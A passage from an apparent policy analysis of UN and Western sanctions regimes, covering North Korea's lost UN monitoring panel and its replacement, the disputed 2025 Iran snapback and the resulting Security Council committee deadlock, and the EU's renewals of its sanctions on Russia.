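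France then threatened to veto lifting the sanctions because it wanted more than the $33 million, about $194,000 per victim, for which it had settled the UTA case in 1999. It dropped the threat after the families agreed on a framework for a better deal. On 12 September 2003 the Council ended the sanctions by thirteen votes, with France and the United States abstaining, according to PBS News Hour's *U.N. Votes to Lift Sanctions Against Libya* (2003). Libya had agreed to pay over $1 billion when the sanctions were formally lifted, even though they had not restricted any flights or bank accounts for more than four years.

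## How the North Korea sanctions lost their UN monitor (2006–2026)

Russia, unlike the African governments that defied the Libya sanctions, can veto Security Council resolutions. Since 2023 it has imported weapons from North Korea in breach of sanctions it voted for, and in 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that was investigating the trade.

### Ten resolutions in eleven years

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Days later the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1718, which ordered the country to give up its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, banned trade in heavy arms with it and created a sanctions committee. By December 2017 North Korea had carried out five more nuclear tests and the Council had adopted nine more resolutions. China and Russia voted for all ten. *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea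 and Russia* (2025) lists the resolutions. It is the first report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven states that now tracks violations.

The early resolutions concentrated on arms, weapons technology and the people and companies behind the weapons programmes. From 2016 the Council also restricted the ordinary trade that earned North Korea foreign currency.

| Resolution | Coal exports | Refined oil imports | Workers abroad |
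|---|---|---|---|
| 2270 (March 2016) | Banned, except for "livelihood purposes" | – | – |
| 2321 (November 2016) | At most 7.5 million tonnes or about $400 million a year | – | – |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Banned | – | No increase in numbers |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Banned | 2 million barrels a year from 2018 | No new work permits |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Banned | 500,000 barrels a year | All to return by December 2019 |

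The first coal ban did little because it exempted purchases that importers said supported North Korean livelihoods. China bought more North Korean coal in 2016 than in 2015. The later limits had no such exemption. South Korea's trade agency, KOTRA, estimated North Korea's exports at about $2.8 billion in 2016, $1.8 billion in 2017 and $240 million in 2018, a fall of 91% in two years. Most of those exports had gone to China, so the fall means Chinese customs officers were enforcing the bans. North Korea's imports fell by less than a third.

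These figures cover only declared trade, so they miss the coal and oil transferred between ships at sea. Trade after 2019 is a poor measure of the sanctions' effect, because North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19. But North Korea's diplomacy also suggests that the sanctions hurt. At the failed Hanoi summit with President Trump in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle part of his main nuclear complex. His foreign minister said that in return North Korea wanted relief from five resolutions adopted in 2016 and 2017.

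### China and Russia turn against new sanctions

In December 2019 China and Russia proposed a Security Council resolution to lift the bans on North Korean textiles and seafood and end the requirement that countries send North Korean workers home, but it never came to a vote. They argued that the sanctions were harming civilians, and they have since blocked Council statements on North Korea's missile launches, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026).

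In resolution 2397, the Council had tried to settle the next round of sanctions in advance by stating that it "will take action" to restrict North Korea's oil imports further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched several in early 2022, and the United States drafted a resolution with lower oil limits. On 26 May thirteen members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it, their first vetoes of sanctions on North Korea. They could block the limits because the promise in resolution 2397 needed a new vote to take effect, unlike the suspension of the Libya sanctions.

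China and Russia had stopped adding sanctions, but both still voted to renew the monitoring panel's mandate in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and again in March 2023.

### Russia's purchases of North Korean weapons

Russia was using up artillery shells in Ukraine faster than its factories could replace them, and North Korea had large stocks in Soviet calibres. North Korea began shipping munitions to Russia in the late summer of 2023. The MSMT reports that Russia had received more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods by the spring of 2025, and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. One participating government put the 2024 total at up to 9 million rounds in 49 shipments. The Open Source Centre, a British non-profit, at first estimated shipments of 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025, counting only the most common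 calibres. In March 2026 it put the total since mid-2023 at between 8 and 11 million.

In late 2024 North Korea also sent more than 11,000 soldiers to fight in Russia's Kursk region. Russia gave it air-defence vehicles, jamming equipment and far more refined oil than the yearly limit allowed. Both governments confirmed the deployment in April 2025, and North Korea cited a mutual defence treaty the two countries had signed in June 2024.

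The trade that Russia gave up by complying (T in the earlier inequality) had been small, because North Korea was a poor neighbour with little to sell. During the war in Ukraine, it grew to include ammunition that Russia could hardly buy anywhere else. The consequences of being caught (F) were small, because Russia could veto any UN penalty and was already under heavy Western sanctions over the war. Britain and the United States had also let goods through when the sanctions on Rhodesia became inconvenient, but those goods were oil and chrome. Russia bought weapons that the sanctions banned North Korea from exporting, and the money went to a government whose missile programme Russia had voted to end.

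### What the panel did

The Council created the panel in 2009. Its eight experts always included one from each of the five permanent members, one from Japan and one from South Korea. Over fifteen years the panel wrote twenty reports on weapons development, smuggling and finance, the last 615 pages long (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*).

In RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, Aaron Arnold, the panel's finance expert from 2019 to 2021, described how the reports worked. All eight experts had to agree on the text, including the Chinese and Russian ones. Governments disliked seeing their countries named, so many tried to stay out of the reports. Banks and customs services used the cases to work out what the rules required, which helped poorer countries most, because they could not afford their own investigators.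 Until 2017 the Council also used the panel's recommendations to decide whom to sanction, but it has listed nobody since.

China and Russia had been weakening the panel for years before 2024. Arnold says they got its budget cut, restricted its travel and sometimes threatened to end it unless the sanctions committee accepted changes to the panel's mandate. Green and colleagues report that the Chinese and Russian experts routinely challenged their colleagues' evidence. In 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report. Some experts were also suspected of taking instructions from their governments.

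### The veto of 28 March 2024

When talks on renewing the panel began in March 2024, Russia proposed requiring the Council to renew the sanctions themselves every year as well, which would have allowed a single Russian veto to end them. The United States called the terms "completely unacceptable". China supported the proposal (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*), although Chinese diplomats seem to have been surprised by it.

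The United States, Japan and South Korea, the panel's strongest supporters, were prepared to weaken its monitoring to keep it. They offered China less frequent publication of the panel's reports, which embarrassed Chinese companies, and hoped that China would then restrain Russia. Chinese diplomats replied that they had no leverage over a Russian veto. On 28 March thirteen members voted to renew the mandate, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. The panel closed on 30 April. The sanctions stayed in force because, unlike the panel, they have no end date.

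Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, gave two main reasons. He said the panel spread "biased information" to serve Western policy, and the sanctions were "disconnected from reality" because pressure had not worked. France, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States answered that Russia was trying to silence investigations into its own violations.

The charge of bias is hard to reconcile with a Russian expert's approval of the panel's reports. Nebenzia had a stronger case about the weapons programme, which the sanctions had plainly not stopped. But the panel's job was to report violations, and closing it could not make the sanctions more effective or more humane. The timing also favours the sponsors' explanation. Russia had complained about the panel in 2023 but still voted to renew it. Within a year, Russia was importing North Korean shells and missiles, and the panel had started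 to investigate.

The panel kept working until its mandate ran out. In April three of its experts went to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January. According to press reports, they concluded that it was a North Korean Hwasong-11.

### The eleven-state replacement

The sanctions committee could in theory have gathered evidence itself, but it works by consensus, so Russia or China could have stopped it from inviting a briefer or writing to a government. Some Western states suggested a monitoring body under the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Japan and South Korea doubted that enough countries would vote for one, since many regard North Korea as a distant problem. That left a group outside the UN. Green and colleagues recommended basing it in a neutral country and staffing it with people from states that were not American allies.

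The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), founded in October 2024, did not follow that advice. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. Its task is to monitor and report violations of the Council's resolutions, but it has no formal place in the UN, and the Council has not decided how the sanctions committee might use the team's findings. At the beginning of May 2026, the committee had no chair for the year because of the deadlock described earlier.

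The MSMT can publish without Russia's or China's approval, so neither can weaken a report. It covers less ground than the panel did, with three reports in its first two years, each mainly on one kind of violation. Its evidence is also harder for outsiders to check. Much of the first report, on arms transfers, relies on information from an unnamed "MSMT participating state". The account of the missiles is easier to verify, because Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, had examined the debris in Ukraine. One missile carried the number 113, which probably stands for 2024 in the North Korean calendar.

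The second report, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), an outside review, rated it among the most comprehensive accounts of North Korea's cyber operations. According to the MSMT, entities already under UN sanctions direct nearly all of this activity (WorldECR (2025)). The US State Department later claimed that North Korea had stolen more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026)). That would exceed the value of all the country's declared exports in 2017. A coal ban works only if Chinese ports enforce it, whereas the checks that might stop hackers are at cryptocurrency exchanges and the companies they rob.

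Security Council Report says that some Council members feel the MSMT lacks the authority of a Council-mandated body, and suggests that the MSMT admit more states and explain its methods better. The MSMT's own members seem to agree that the panel was better. In September 2026 they again asked the Council to restore it "in the same strength and structure", according to FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*. North Korea calls the MSMT illegal. Russia and China, where the MSMT finds most of the violations, have little to fear from being named by eleven governments that already criticise them. Losing the panel probably matters more in smaller countries, whose officials used to act on its reports because nearly every government trusted those reports.

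### Counting the workers abroad

Resolution 2397 required every country to send North Korean workers home by December 2019. The MSMT's third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned North Korea's government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

The totals look more precise than they are. The MSMT estimates that there are 20,000 to 70,000 workers in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, which leaves only 600 to 1,280 of the totals for all other countries. The odd hundreds come from adding small counts in places such as Tanzania and Laos to very rough figures for China and Russia. Some newspapers quoted only the top of the range. For example, the Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*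 (2026) gives the figure as around 100,000.

The MSMT drew on information from its member governments and on open sources. It admits that it could not independently verify every press report it used, but claims high confidence in its findings. Before publishing, it notified 35 countries and invited them to respond. It printed the replies that contained new information or described action taken.

The two ranges are hard to reconcile. At the lowest worker count, $450 million comes to about $12,600 per worker. But the MSMT puts average wages in Russia at $7,500 a year, and says pay there can be up to five times higher than in China. Either there are well over the minimum number of workers, or a small group of IT workers, who can earn up to $10,000 a month, brings in much of the money.

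Other estimates help only a little. Global Rights Compliance's *New Report Reveals Testimonies of North Koreans Exploited Across Russia* (2026) also counts 100,000 workers, but across 40 countries. The foundation interviewed 21 of them on Russian building sites. According to Human Rights Watch's *North Korea’s Forced Labor Reaching EU Supply Chains* (2026), they earned about $800 a month, of which the state typically took $600, and worked 12 to 16 hours a day after handing over their passports. That would give the state about $7,200 a year from each worker, which is close to the MSMT's wage figure for Russia and slightly more than the 80–90% of that wage that the MSMT thinks the state confiscates.

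The trend in the number of North Korean workers abroad is clearer than the total. China sent home 10,000 to 20,000 workers between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026. Russia brings workers in on student visas, and some of them build military drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan. Lowy Institute's *North Korea's overseas workers fund the regime* describes Chinese brokers advertising North Korean workers on the messaging app WeChat, and Russian staffing agencies advertising them too. These brokers and agencies evidently do not expect to be prosecuted. Daily NK, a news site that relies on sources inside North Korea, reports plans to send up to 28,000 more workers, 24,200 of them to Russia, though this rests on one unnamed source.

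Three sponsors imposed new sanctions the following month. The EU listed three people and four entities on 12 October, Australia two people and two entities on 23 October, and the United States ten people and one entity on 28 October (Segye Ilbo's *한·미 등 11개국·EU, 北 비핵화·대북제재 이행 촉구*). Ten European countries outside the EU aligned themselves with the EU's decision (The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026)). In a joint statement, the MSMT's members and the EU cited MSMT reports as a basis for the listings (Anews' *EU, US, allies urges North Korea to abandon nuclear, missile programs* (2026)).

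These measures bind only the governments that adopted them and those that chose to follow them. The American list covered IT workers and their helpers in North Korea and Russia, although the MSMT places most of the workers in China. The United States was also seeking to resume talks, and Trump had repeatedly called North Korea a "nuclear power", according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions North Korean network accused of defrauding businesses*. His government still officially demands denuclearisation.

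### The weapons programme under sanctions

In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said North Korea had made "very serious" advances. He cited a probable new uranium enrichment plant and more activity at other nuclear sites, and estimated the arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so it depends heavily on satellite images. North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017, but it launched more than 100 ballistic missiles between January 2021 and May 2024. In March 2026 it reportedly tested an improved solid-fuel engine for missiles that could reach the American mainland.

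The sanctions have therefore failed in their stated purpose of making North Korea give up these weapons. The panel's closure cannot explain this failure, because most of the advances came while the panel was at work. Weak enforcement cannot fully explain it either. North Korea carried out its largest nuclear test in September 2017, the year the Council tightened the sanctions most, and it kept its weapons through 2018, when its declared exports had almost disappeared.

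The sanctions may still have slowed the programme. South Korean officials believe they did, giving their country time to improve its defences, and the American ambassador to the UN said in 2024 that sanctions had "hampered" North Korea. Both governments were heavily committed to the policy, so the panel's final report, which Russian and Chinese experts also worked on, is better evidence. It found that North Korea was making more of its own missile parts but still relied on illicit imports for certain materials, and probably for some solid rocket fuel ingredients.

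A state can keep using a bomb design once it has one, but it needs new materials for every missile, so an embargo can keep raising the cost of missiles long after it has failed to stop the first one. Conflict Armament Research found recently made foreign electronics in the North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine, which shows that some parts get past the embargo but also that North Korea still has to buy abroad. Russia has begun to reduce that pressure. According to the MSMT, Russia has supplied data on how the missiles performed in Ukraine, which North Korea has used to improve their guidance.

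## How states came to dispute whether the Iran sanctions exist (2006–2026)

Russia and China hold that the UN sanctions on Iran expired on 18 October 2025, while Britain, France, the United States and most other members of the Security Council hold that these sanctions bind every state. Russia did not claim that the North Korea sanctions had ended when it closed the North Korea panel in 2024.

### UN resolutions and exceptions for oil buyers

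Between July 2006 and June 2010 the Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, and China and Russia voted for all six. The first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which can be used in power stations at low enrichment and in bombs at high enrichment. Resolution 1737 banned the supply of sensitive nuclear and missile technology and created a sanctions committee, now known as the 1737 Committee. Resolution 1747 banned Iranian arms exports. Resolution 1929 banned the sale of heavy weapons to Iran, including tanks and attack helicopters, and created a panel of experts. None of the six resolutions restricted Iran's oil sales.

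The United States and the European Union imposed their own sanctions on Iranian oil. The EU stopped buying Iranian crude in July 2012. Under a US law enacted in December 2011, foreign banks could lose access to the US financial system if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. The law exempted the banks of any country that had significantly cut its purchases, and the State Department reviewed each exemption every 180 days. By the summer of 2012, twenty countries had exemptions, including China, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

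These exceptions tightened the sanctions, because a country had to buy less oil each time to renew its exception. If a country importing 500,000 barrels a day had cut its purchases by a fifth at every renewal, it would have been importing about 205,000 after two years. Governments that would have refused to give up the trade at once could give it up in stages. From February 2013, buyers also had to hold Iran's earnings in accounts in their own countries, and Iran could spend the money mainly on the buying country's goods or on food and medicine. Britain had proposed something similar for Iraq's neighbours in 2001, but they had little to fear from refusing.

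Iran's oil exports roughly halved in two years. An interim deal in November 2013 let the remaining buyers keep their purchases steady. In July 2015, Iran reached a full agreement with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the EU. Iran accepted inspections and a 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment. In return, Security Council resolution 2231 lifted the UN sanctions, and the United States and the EU lifted their main oil sanctions in January 2016.

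### Snapback step by step

The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal. An ordinary resolution to restore them would have needed Russian and Chinese consent, so resolution 2231 had the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted instead. The procedure, known as snapback, has four steps.

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council that it believes Iran is significantly failing to meet its commitments.
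2. This starts a 30-day clock. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president has to propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution, which any permanent member can veto.
4. If the Council has not adopted it when the 30 days end, the six old resolutions apply again.

A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block their return. The suspension of the Libya sanctions had also taken effect without a further vote, but that automatic step favoured Libya.

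Snapback had two weaknesses. It was due to expire with the rest of resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the resolution did not say who would decide whether a notification was valid.

### The American withdrawal and the failed snapback of 2020

President Trump left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. In November he restored the oil sanctions but exempted eight buyers, and he ended those exemptions in May 2019. European governments opposed these moves, and the EU forbade its companies to comply with the sanctions. Most large European companies left Iran anyway, since the American market was worth far more to them. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019.

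A UN ban on arms sales to Iran was due to expire in October 2020. When the United States proposed extending it that August, only the Dominican Republic joined it in voting in favour. The United States then started snapback, the process for restoring earlier UN sanctions, arguing that resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant in the nuclear deal it had left. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members opposed the move, including Britain and France. The Council's presidents took no action, and the Secretary-General did not restore the sanctions committee. In September the United States declared the sanctions back in force, but hardly any other government acted on the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

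### American enforcement and Iran's oil exports

The table gives rough estimates of Iran's exports of crude oil and condensate, a light oil from gas fields. Estimates for the years since 2018 can differ by several hundred thousand barrels a day, because many tankers switch off their transponders.

| Year | American policy | Exports (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Few penalties for oil buyers | 2.5 |
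| 2012 | Exceptions for buyers that cut purchases | 1.5 |
| 2013 | Earnings held in buyers' countries | 1.1 |
| 2014–2015 | Buyers may hold purchases steady | 1.1–1.4 |
| 2016 | Oil sanctions lifted | 2 |
| 2017 | Oil sanctions lifted | 2.5 |
| 2018 | Sanctions restored in November | 2.5 in spring, about 1 by December |
| 2019 | Exceptions ended in May | 0.5 or less by autumn |
| 2020 | Strict enforcement, during the pandemic | 0.5 |
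| 2021 | Talks on reviving the deal | 0.7–1 |
| 2022 | Few penalties for Chinese buyers | 1 |
| 2023 | Few penalties for Chinese buyers | 1.3 |
| 2024 | Somewhat more penalties | 1.5 |
| 2025 | Sanctions on individual Chinese refineries | 1.7–2 |
| September 2026 | Naval blockade | 0 |

Iran's oil exports roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, though the American sanctions stayed in force. The Biden administration denied relaxing the sanctions, but it had a motive to tolerate some violations because it was negotiating with Iran and, after Russia invaded Ukraine, also had reason to keep oil on the world market.

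Nearly all the oil went to China, mostly to small independent refineries known as "teapots". China's large state oil companies had mostly stopped buying in 2019, because they had business abroad that American penalties could damage. The teapots had little such business, and buying Iranian oil at a discount improved their thin margins. In terms of the earlier inequality, they gained more from the trade (T) than the state companies did and had less to lose from being caught (F). Traders often relabelled the cargoes as Malaysian, so Chinese customs statistics showed almost no Iranian oil.

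In February 2025 Trump ordered a return to "maximum pressure", and his government began to sanction individual teapot refineries. Iran's oil exports did not fall as they had in 2019. Before the blockade of 2026 they were about two million barrels a day, according to the economist Robin Brooks's *The US Blockade of Iran Holds* (2026). In 2018 Iran had sold oil to Indian, Japanese, Korean and European companies that needed access to dollars. By 2025 those companies had stopped buying, and Iran's remaining customers had already shown that they could trade without that access.

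The Security Council had never banned buying Iranian oil, so China, which recognises only the Council's sanctions, could reject the American ones and still claim to obey international law. When the UN sanctions returned in 2025, China disputed that they existed.

### The snapback of September 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was not meeting its commitments. They had to act by mid-September for the 30-day period to end before resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had since restricted inspections. The three governments offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Britain's ambassador told the Council that Iran had not met these conditions, according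 to the UN record of the debate.

No member had proposed a resolution by 8 September, so South Korea proposed one as Council president (Security Council Report, 2025). On 19 September Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without the British, French and American vetoes.

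China and Russia then proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, to leave time for diplomacy. The proposal failed by the same margin on 26 September, according to the UN. The sanctions returned the next day at 8 p.m. New York time, or midnight GMT (Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025)). They again included an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans, and restrictions on Iran's missile programme and nuclear technology.

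### The two legal positions

Britain argues that a participant only has to notify the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance. In its view, the sanctions returned automatically and became binding on all UN members once the 30 days had passed without a resolution. It says the completed snapback also cancelled the clause that would have ended resolution 2231 in October. The UN Secretariat agrees that the sanctions have applied since 27 September 2025. It put the 1737 Committee's website and sanctions list back online, according to the UN record of a Council meeting in June 2026.

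Russia and China reply that the snapback never happened, because the three European governments had no right to start it. Russia calls them "chronic violators" of the deal. For example, they had kept missile-related sanctions that they were due to lift in October 2023. China adds that the American withdrawal caused the crisis and left Iran "no choice" but to cut back its compliance. If the European notification was void, resolution 2231 expired on schedule and ended the Council's involvement. Iran repeated this position in a letter of 2 December 2026, objecting that the Secretary-General was still reporting on an expired resolution (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*).

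The text favours the Western position. The snapback procedure was designed to work without a consensus in the Council, though China has also objected that the Council never reached one. A more serious charge is that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves. In a 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that a party that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. But Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, so the same principle would weaken its own claim to sanctions relief.

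Russia and China have a partial precedent from 2020, when nearly the whole Council treated an American notification as void. But the United States had announced that it was leaving the deal, while Britain, France and Germany never left. The Secretariat also declined to restore the sanctions machinery in 2020 but restored it in 2025.

No court has ruled on whether the sanctions still exist, and a ruling might change little. Customs officers follow their own country's law, and in Russia and China that law depends on governments that consider the sanctions void. Both countries can now trade in arms with Iran without admitting to a violation.

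### A committee without a chair

Russia and China could not end the restored sanctions by a vote. But the committee decides by consensus, so they could keep it from working by blocking its decisions, even while denying that it existed.

In March 2026 the United States, then president of the Security Council, drafted a report on the restored sanctions committee's first six months. The committee had not met in that time. It had received nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and had not objected to any, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Each time, China and Russia wrote that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions. They then blocked the report.

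In April China and Russia opposed an American request to update the sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). They also rejected all eight candidates the Secretariat proposed for the panel of experts, according to diplomats quoted by The National. They could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because vetoes do not apply to votes on procedure. In March, June and October, members voted eleven to two to hold the meetings that China and Russia opposed, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

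The dispute also left the Council's other sanctions committees without chairs for 2026. Members traditionally agree on all the chairs as a package, and Russia and China refused any package that included the Iran committee. The United States had first held up agreement by opposing Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee, apparently because of tensions between the two countries' presidents. Colombia gave up the bid in December 2025. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how Colombia then tried to settle the dispute over Iran.

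Under Colombia's plan, members would agree informally on a chair for the Iran committee, and the committee would appoint that person at its own meeting. The Council would publish a list of all the other chairs, so Russia and China would not have to approve a list that mentioned the Iran committee. Britain, France and the United States, which had insisted on a single package, apparently accepted the plan. Russia and China resisted it because the Iran committee would still have to meet.

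Each month's Council president has filled in for the missing committee chairs, but only for urgent tasks. The committees could not hear from UN agencies, or from their own experts between reports. Some members apparently preferred this arrangement because they thought normal work would remove the pressure to agree. In August the ten elected members and five incoming ones protested publicly. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the snapback (Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). Members still had not agreed by mid-September, and the dispute over Iran had weakened the monitoring of other sanctions whose validity nobody disputed.

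### The veto of 17 September 2026

The panel of experts had formally existed since the snapback but never had any members. Its mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026, while the committee has no end date (The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). The United States proposed extending the panel's mandate by a year. On 17 September eleven Security Council members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, which ended the panel before it had investigated anything.

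Russia's ambassador said the resolution had no legal basis. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, said the panel would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. The American ambassador had already accused Russia of repeatedly acquiring Iranian ballistic missiles and of sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, according to an editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster. The helicopter deliveries, if they happened, would breach resolution 1929, since they came after the snapback. The missile purchases would breach resolution 1747 only if they took place while it was in force. The accusations come from a government at war with Iran, and a panel could have tested them.

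Locetta described the veto as part of a wider effort against expert monitoring. The panels on Mali and North Korea had already closed, and she said members had delayed or refused appointments to the panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic (NDTV). Delaying appointments can stop an investigation as effectively as a veto, and it needs no public vote. France promised to study other ways of enforcing the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that replaced the North Korea panel.

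The General Assembly, which could discuss the veto but not overturn it, held a debate on it on 1 October. Britain's ambassador conceded there that losing the panel would make the committee's work harder (Newsroom America, *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026).

### War, blockade and the missing uranium

The argument in the Council continued during the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran struck back at Israel and the Gulf states and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. After a ceasefire in April, the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports. It lifted the blockade in early summer, when the two sides reached a preliminary deal, and restored it in mid-July after the deal collapsed.

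The blockade stopped Iran's crude exports, which years of financial penalties had failed to do. In September Iran exported no crude oil, for the first time since the tracking company Kpler began monitoring its exports in 2013 (World Israel News' *Iran exports $1 billion in petroleum products despite US naval blockade* (2026)). China had depended on Iran for up to about 13% of its seaborne crude imports, and its independent "teapot" refiners had ignored American sanctions for years. When the blockade cut off their supply, the teapots turned to Iraqi oil, which cost more than the discounted Iranian cargoes but less than Russian oil, according to Bloomberg's *China refiners turn to Iraqi oil*.

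Some trade in other products continued. Kpler counted more than 180 cargoes of cooking gas, fuel and petrochemicals during the blockade, worth about $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade of Hormuz*. The US military claims to have stopped more than $33 billion in oil exports. On those figures, about 3% of the combined value got through. At least 71 of the cargoes went to the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner that Iran had attacked during the war. The UAE had closed down parts of Iran's smuggling networks, but evidently not all of them. A former US Treasury official said the Gulf states were "desperate for stability", which would give them a reason to restrict trade with Iran while quietly allowing some of it.

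The Royal Navy's patrol off Beira closed one route, but the oil took others. Iran has overland routes through Iraq and a sea route to Russia across the Caspian, but neither could replace its tanker exports. The American blockade is an act of war that the Council has not authorised, so its results are evidence about what force can stop rather than about sanctions. Brooks, who considers the blockade a success, argued in November that its best moment had passed, because Iran could expect to outlast it after the American midterm elections.

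The larger purpose of the sanctions was to keep Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon, and oil exports are a poor measure of whether they were achieving that. The sanctions of 2012 and 2013 probably helped bring about the 2015 deal. The deeper cut in exports after 2018 produced no new deal, and Iran responded by enriching more uranium. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. That would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, by the agency's usual yardstick of about 42 kilograms per bomb.

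Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where this uranium is. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 because of the bombing. In October 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that the inspectors had been ready to return for months, but that Iran was admitting them only to the Bushehr power station (News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)). The agency's board had referred Iran to the Council in September, for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

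## How the coalition against Russia has held and slackened (2014–2026)

Russia can veto any UN sanctions on itself, so the sanctions over its attacks on Ukraine come from a coalition of the European Union, the United States, Britain, the other G7 countries and partners such as Australia. Any of the EU's 27 governments can block a new EU sanction, or block an existing one each time it comes up for renewal.

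### The measures of 2014 and 2022

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. The EU and the United States first froze the assets of some officials and banned them from travelling. In July, after a Russian-made missile shot down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine, they added economic sanctions. The EU restricted long-term lending to Russian state banks, new arms contracts, and the sale of equipment for Arctic, deep-water and shale oil. It did not restrict gas, and its members could still buy unlimited amounts of Russian oil. These sanctions survived every renewal for more than seven years, probably because they cost the countries imposing them so little, but they did not deter the full-scale invasion of February 2022.

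The coalition then froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and cut large Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system. The EU, which had been Russia's main energy customer, banned most imports of Russian oil. China and India now take 85% of Russia's energy exports, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU report confirms Trump threw Russian energy sector an economic lifeline* (2026).

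### Renewal by unanimity

The EU's economic sanctions cover whole sectors, such as energy and finance. Its individual listings freeze the assets of named people and companies. Until 2026, both had to be renewed every six months. The six-month term for individual listings was a concession to Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, who used each expiry date to demand further concessions (Newsbomb's *Σλοβακία* (2026), relaying POLITICO). In September 2025, a request by Hungary and Slovakia held up the renewal until three days before the deadline (Euronews (2025)).

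Orbán also delayed the EU's 20th sanctions package, which passed in April 2026 after Hungary's leadership changed (News, *EU adopts new sanctions package against Russia, targets energy, finance, defense sectors*, 2026). In June the EU renewed the economic sanctions until 31 July 2027, the first time it had extended them for twelve months.

Slovakia refused to do the same for the individual listings. It insisted on a six-month extension and wanted several people removed, as Censor.NET's *European Union fails to extend sanctions against Russia for one year* (2026) reports. France then joined Slovakia in asking the EU to drop Alisher Usmanov, a Russian-Uzbek metals billionaire. With the deadline a day away, ambassadors extended the listings by seven days (The Straits Times, *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal*, 2026).

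On 22 September 2026 they reached a deal. The EU removed Usmanov and the banker Mikhail Fridman, whose removal Luxembourg had supported, and renewed the rest of the list for three years. More than 3,000 people and entities remain listed, according to *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026), by the Russian investigative site The Insider. Latvia had resisted the removals, and all three Baltic states put both men on their national lists, according to Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026).

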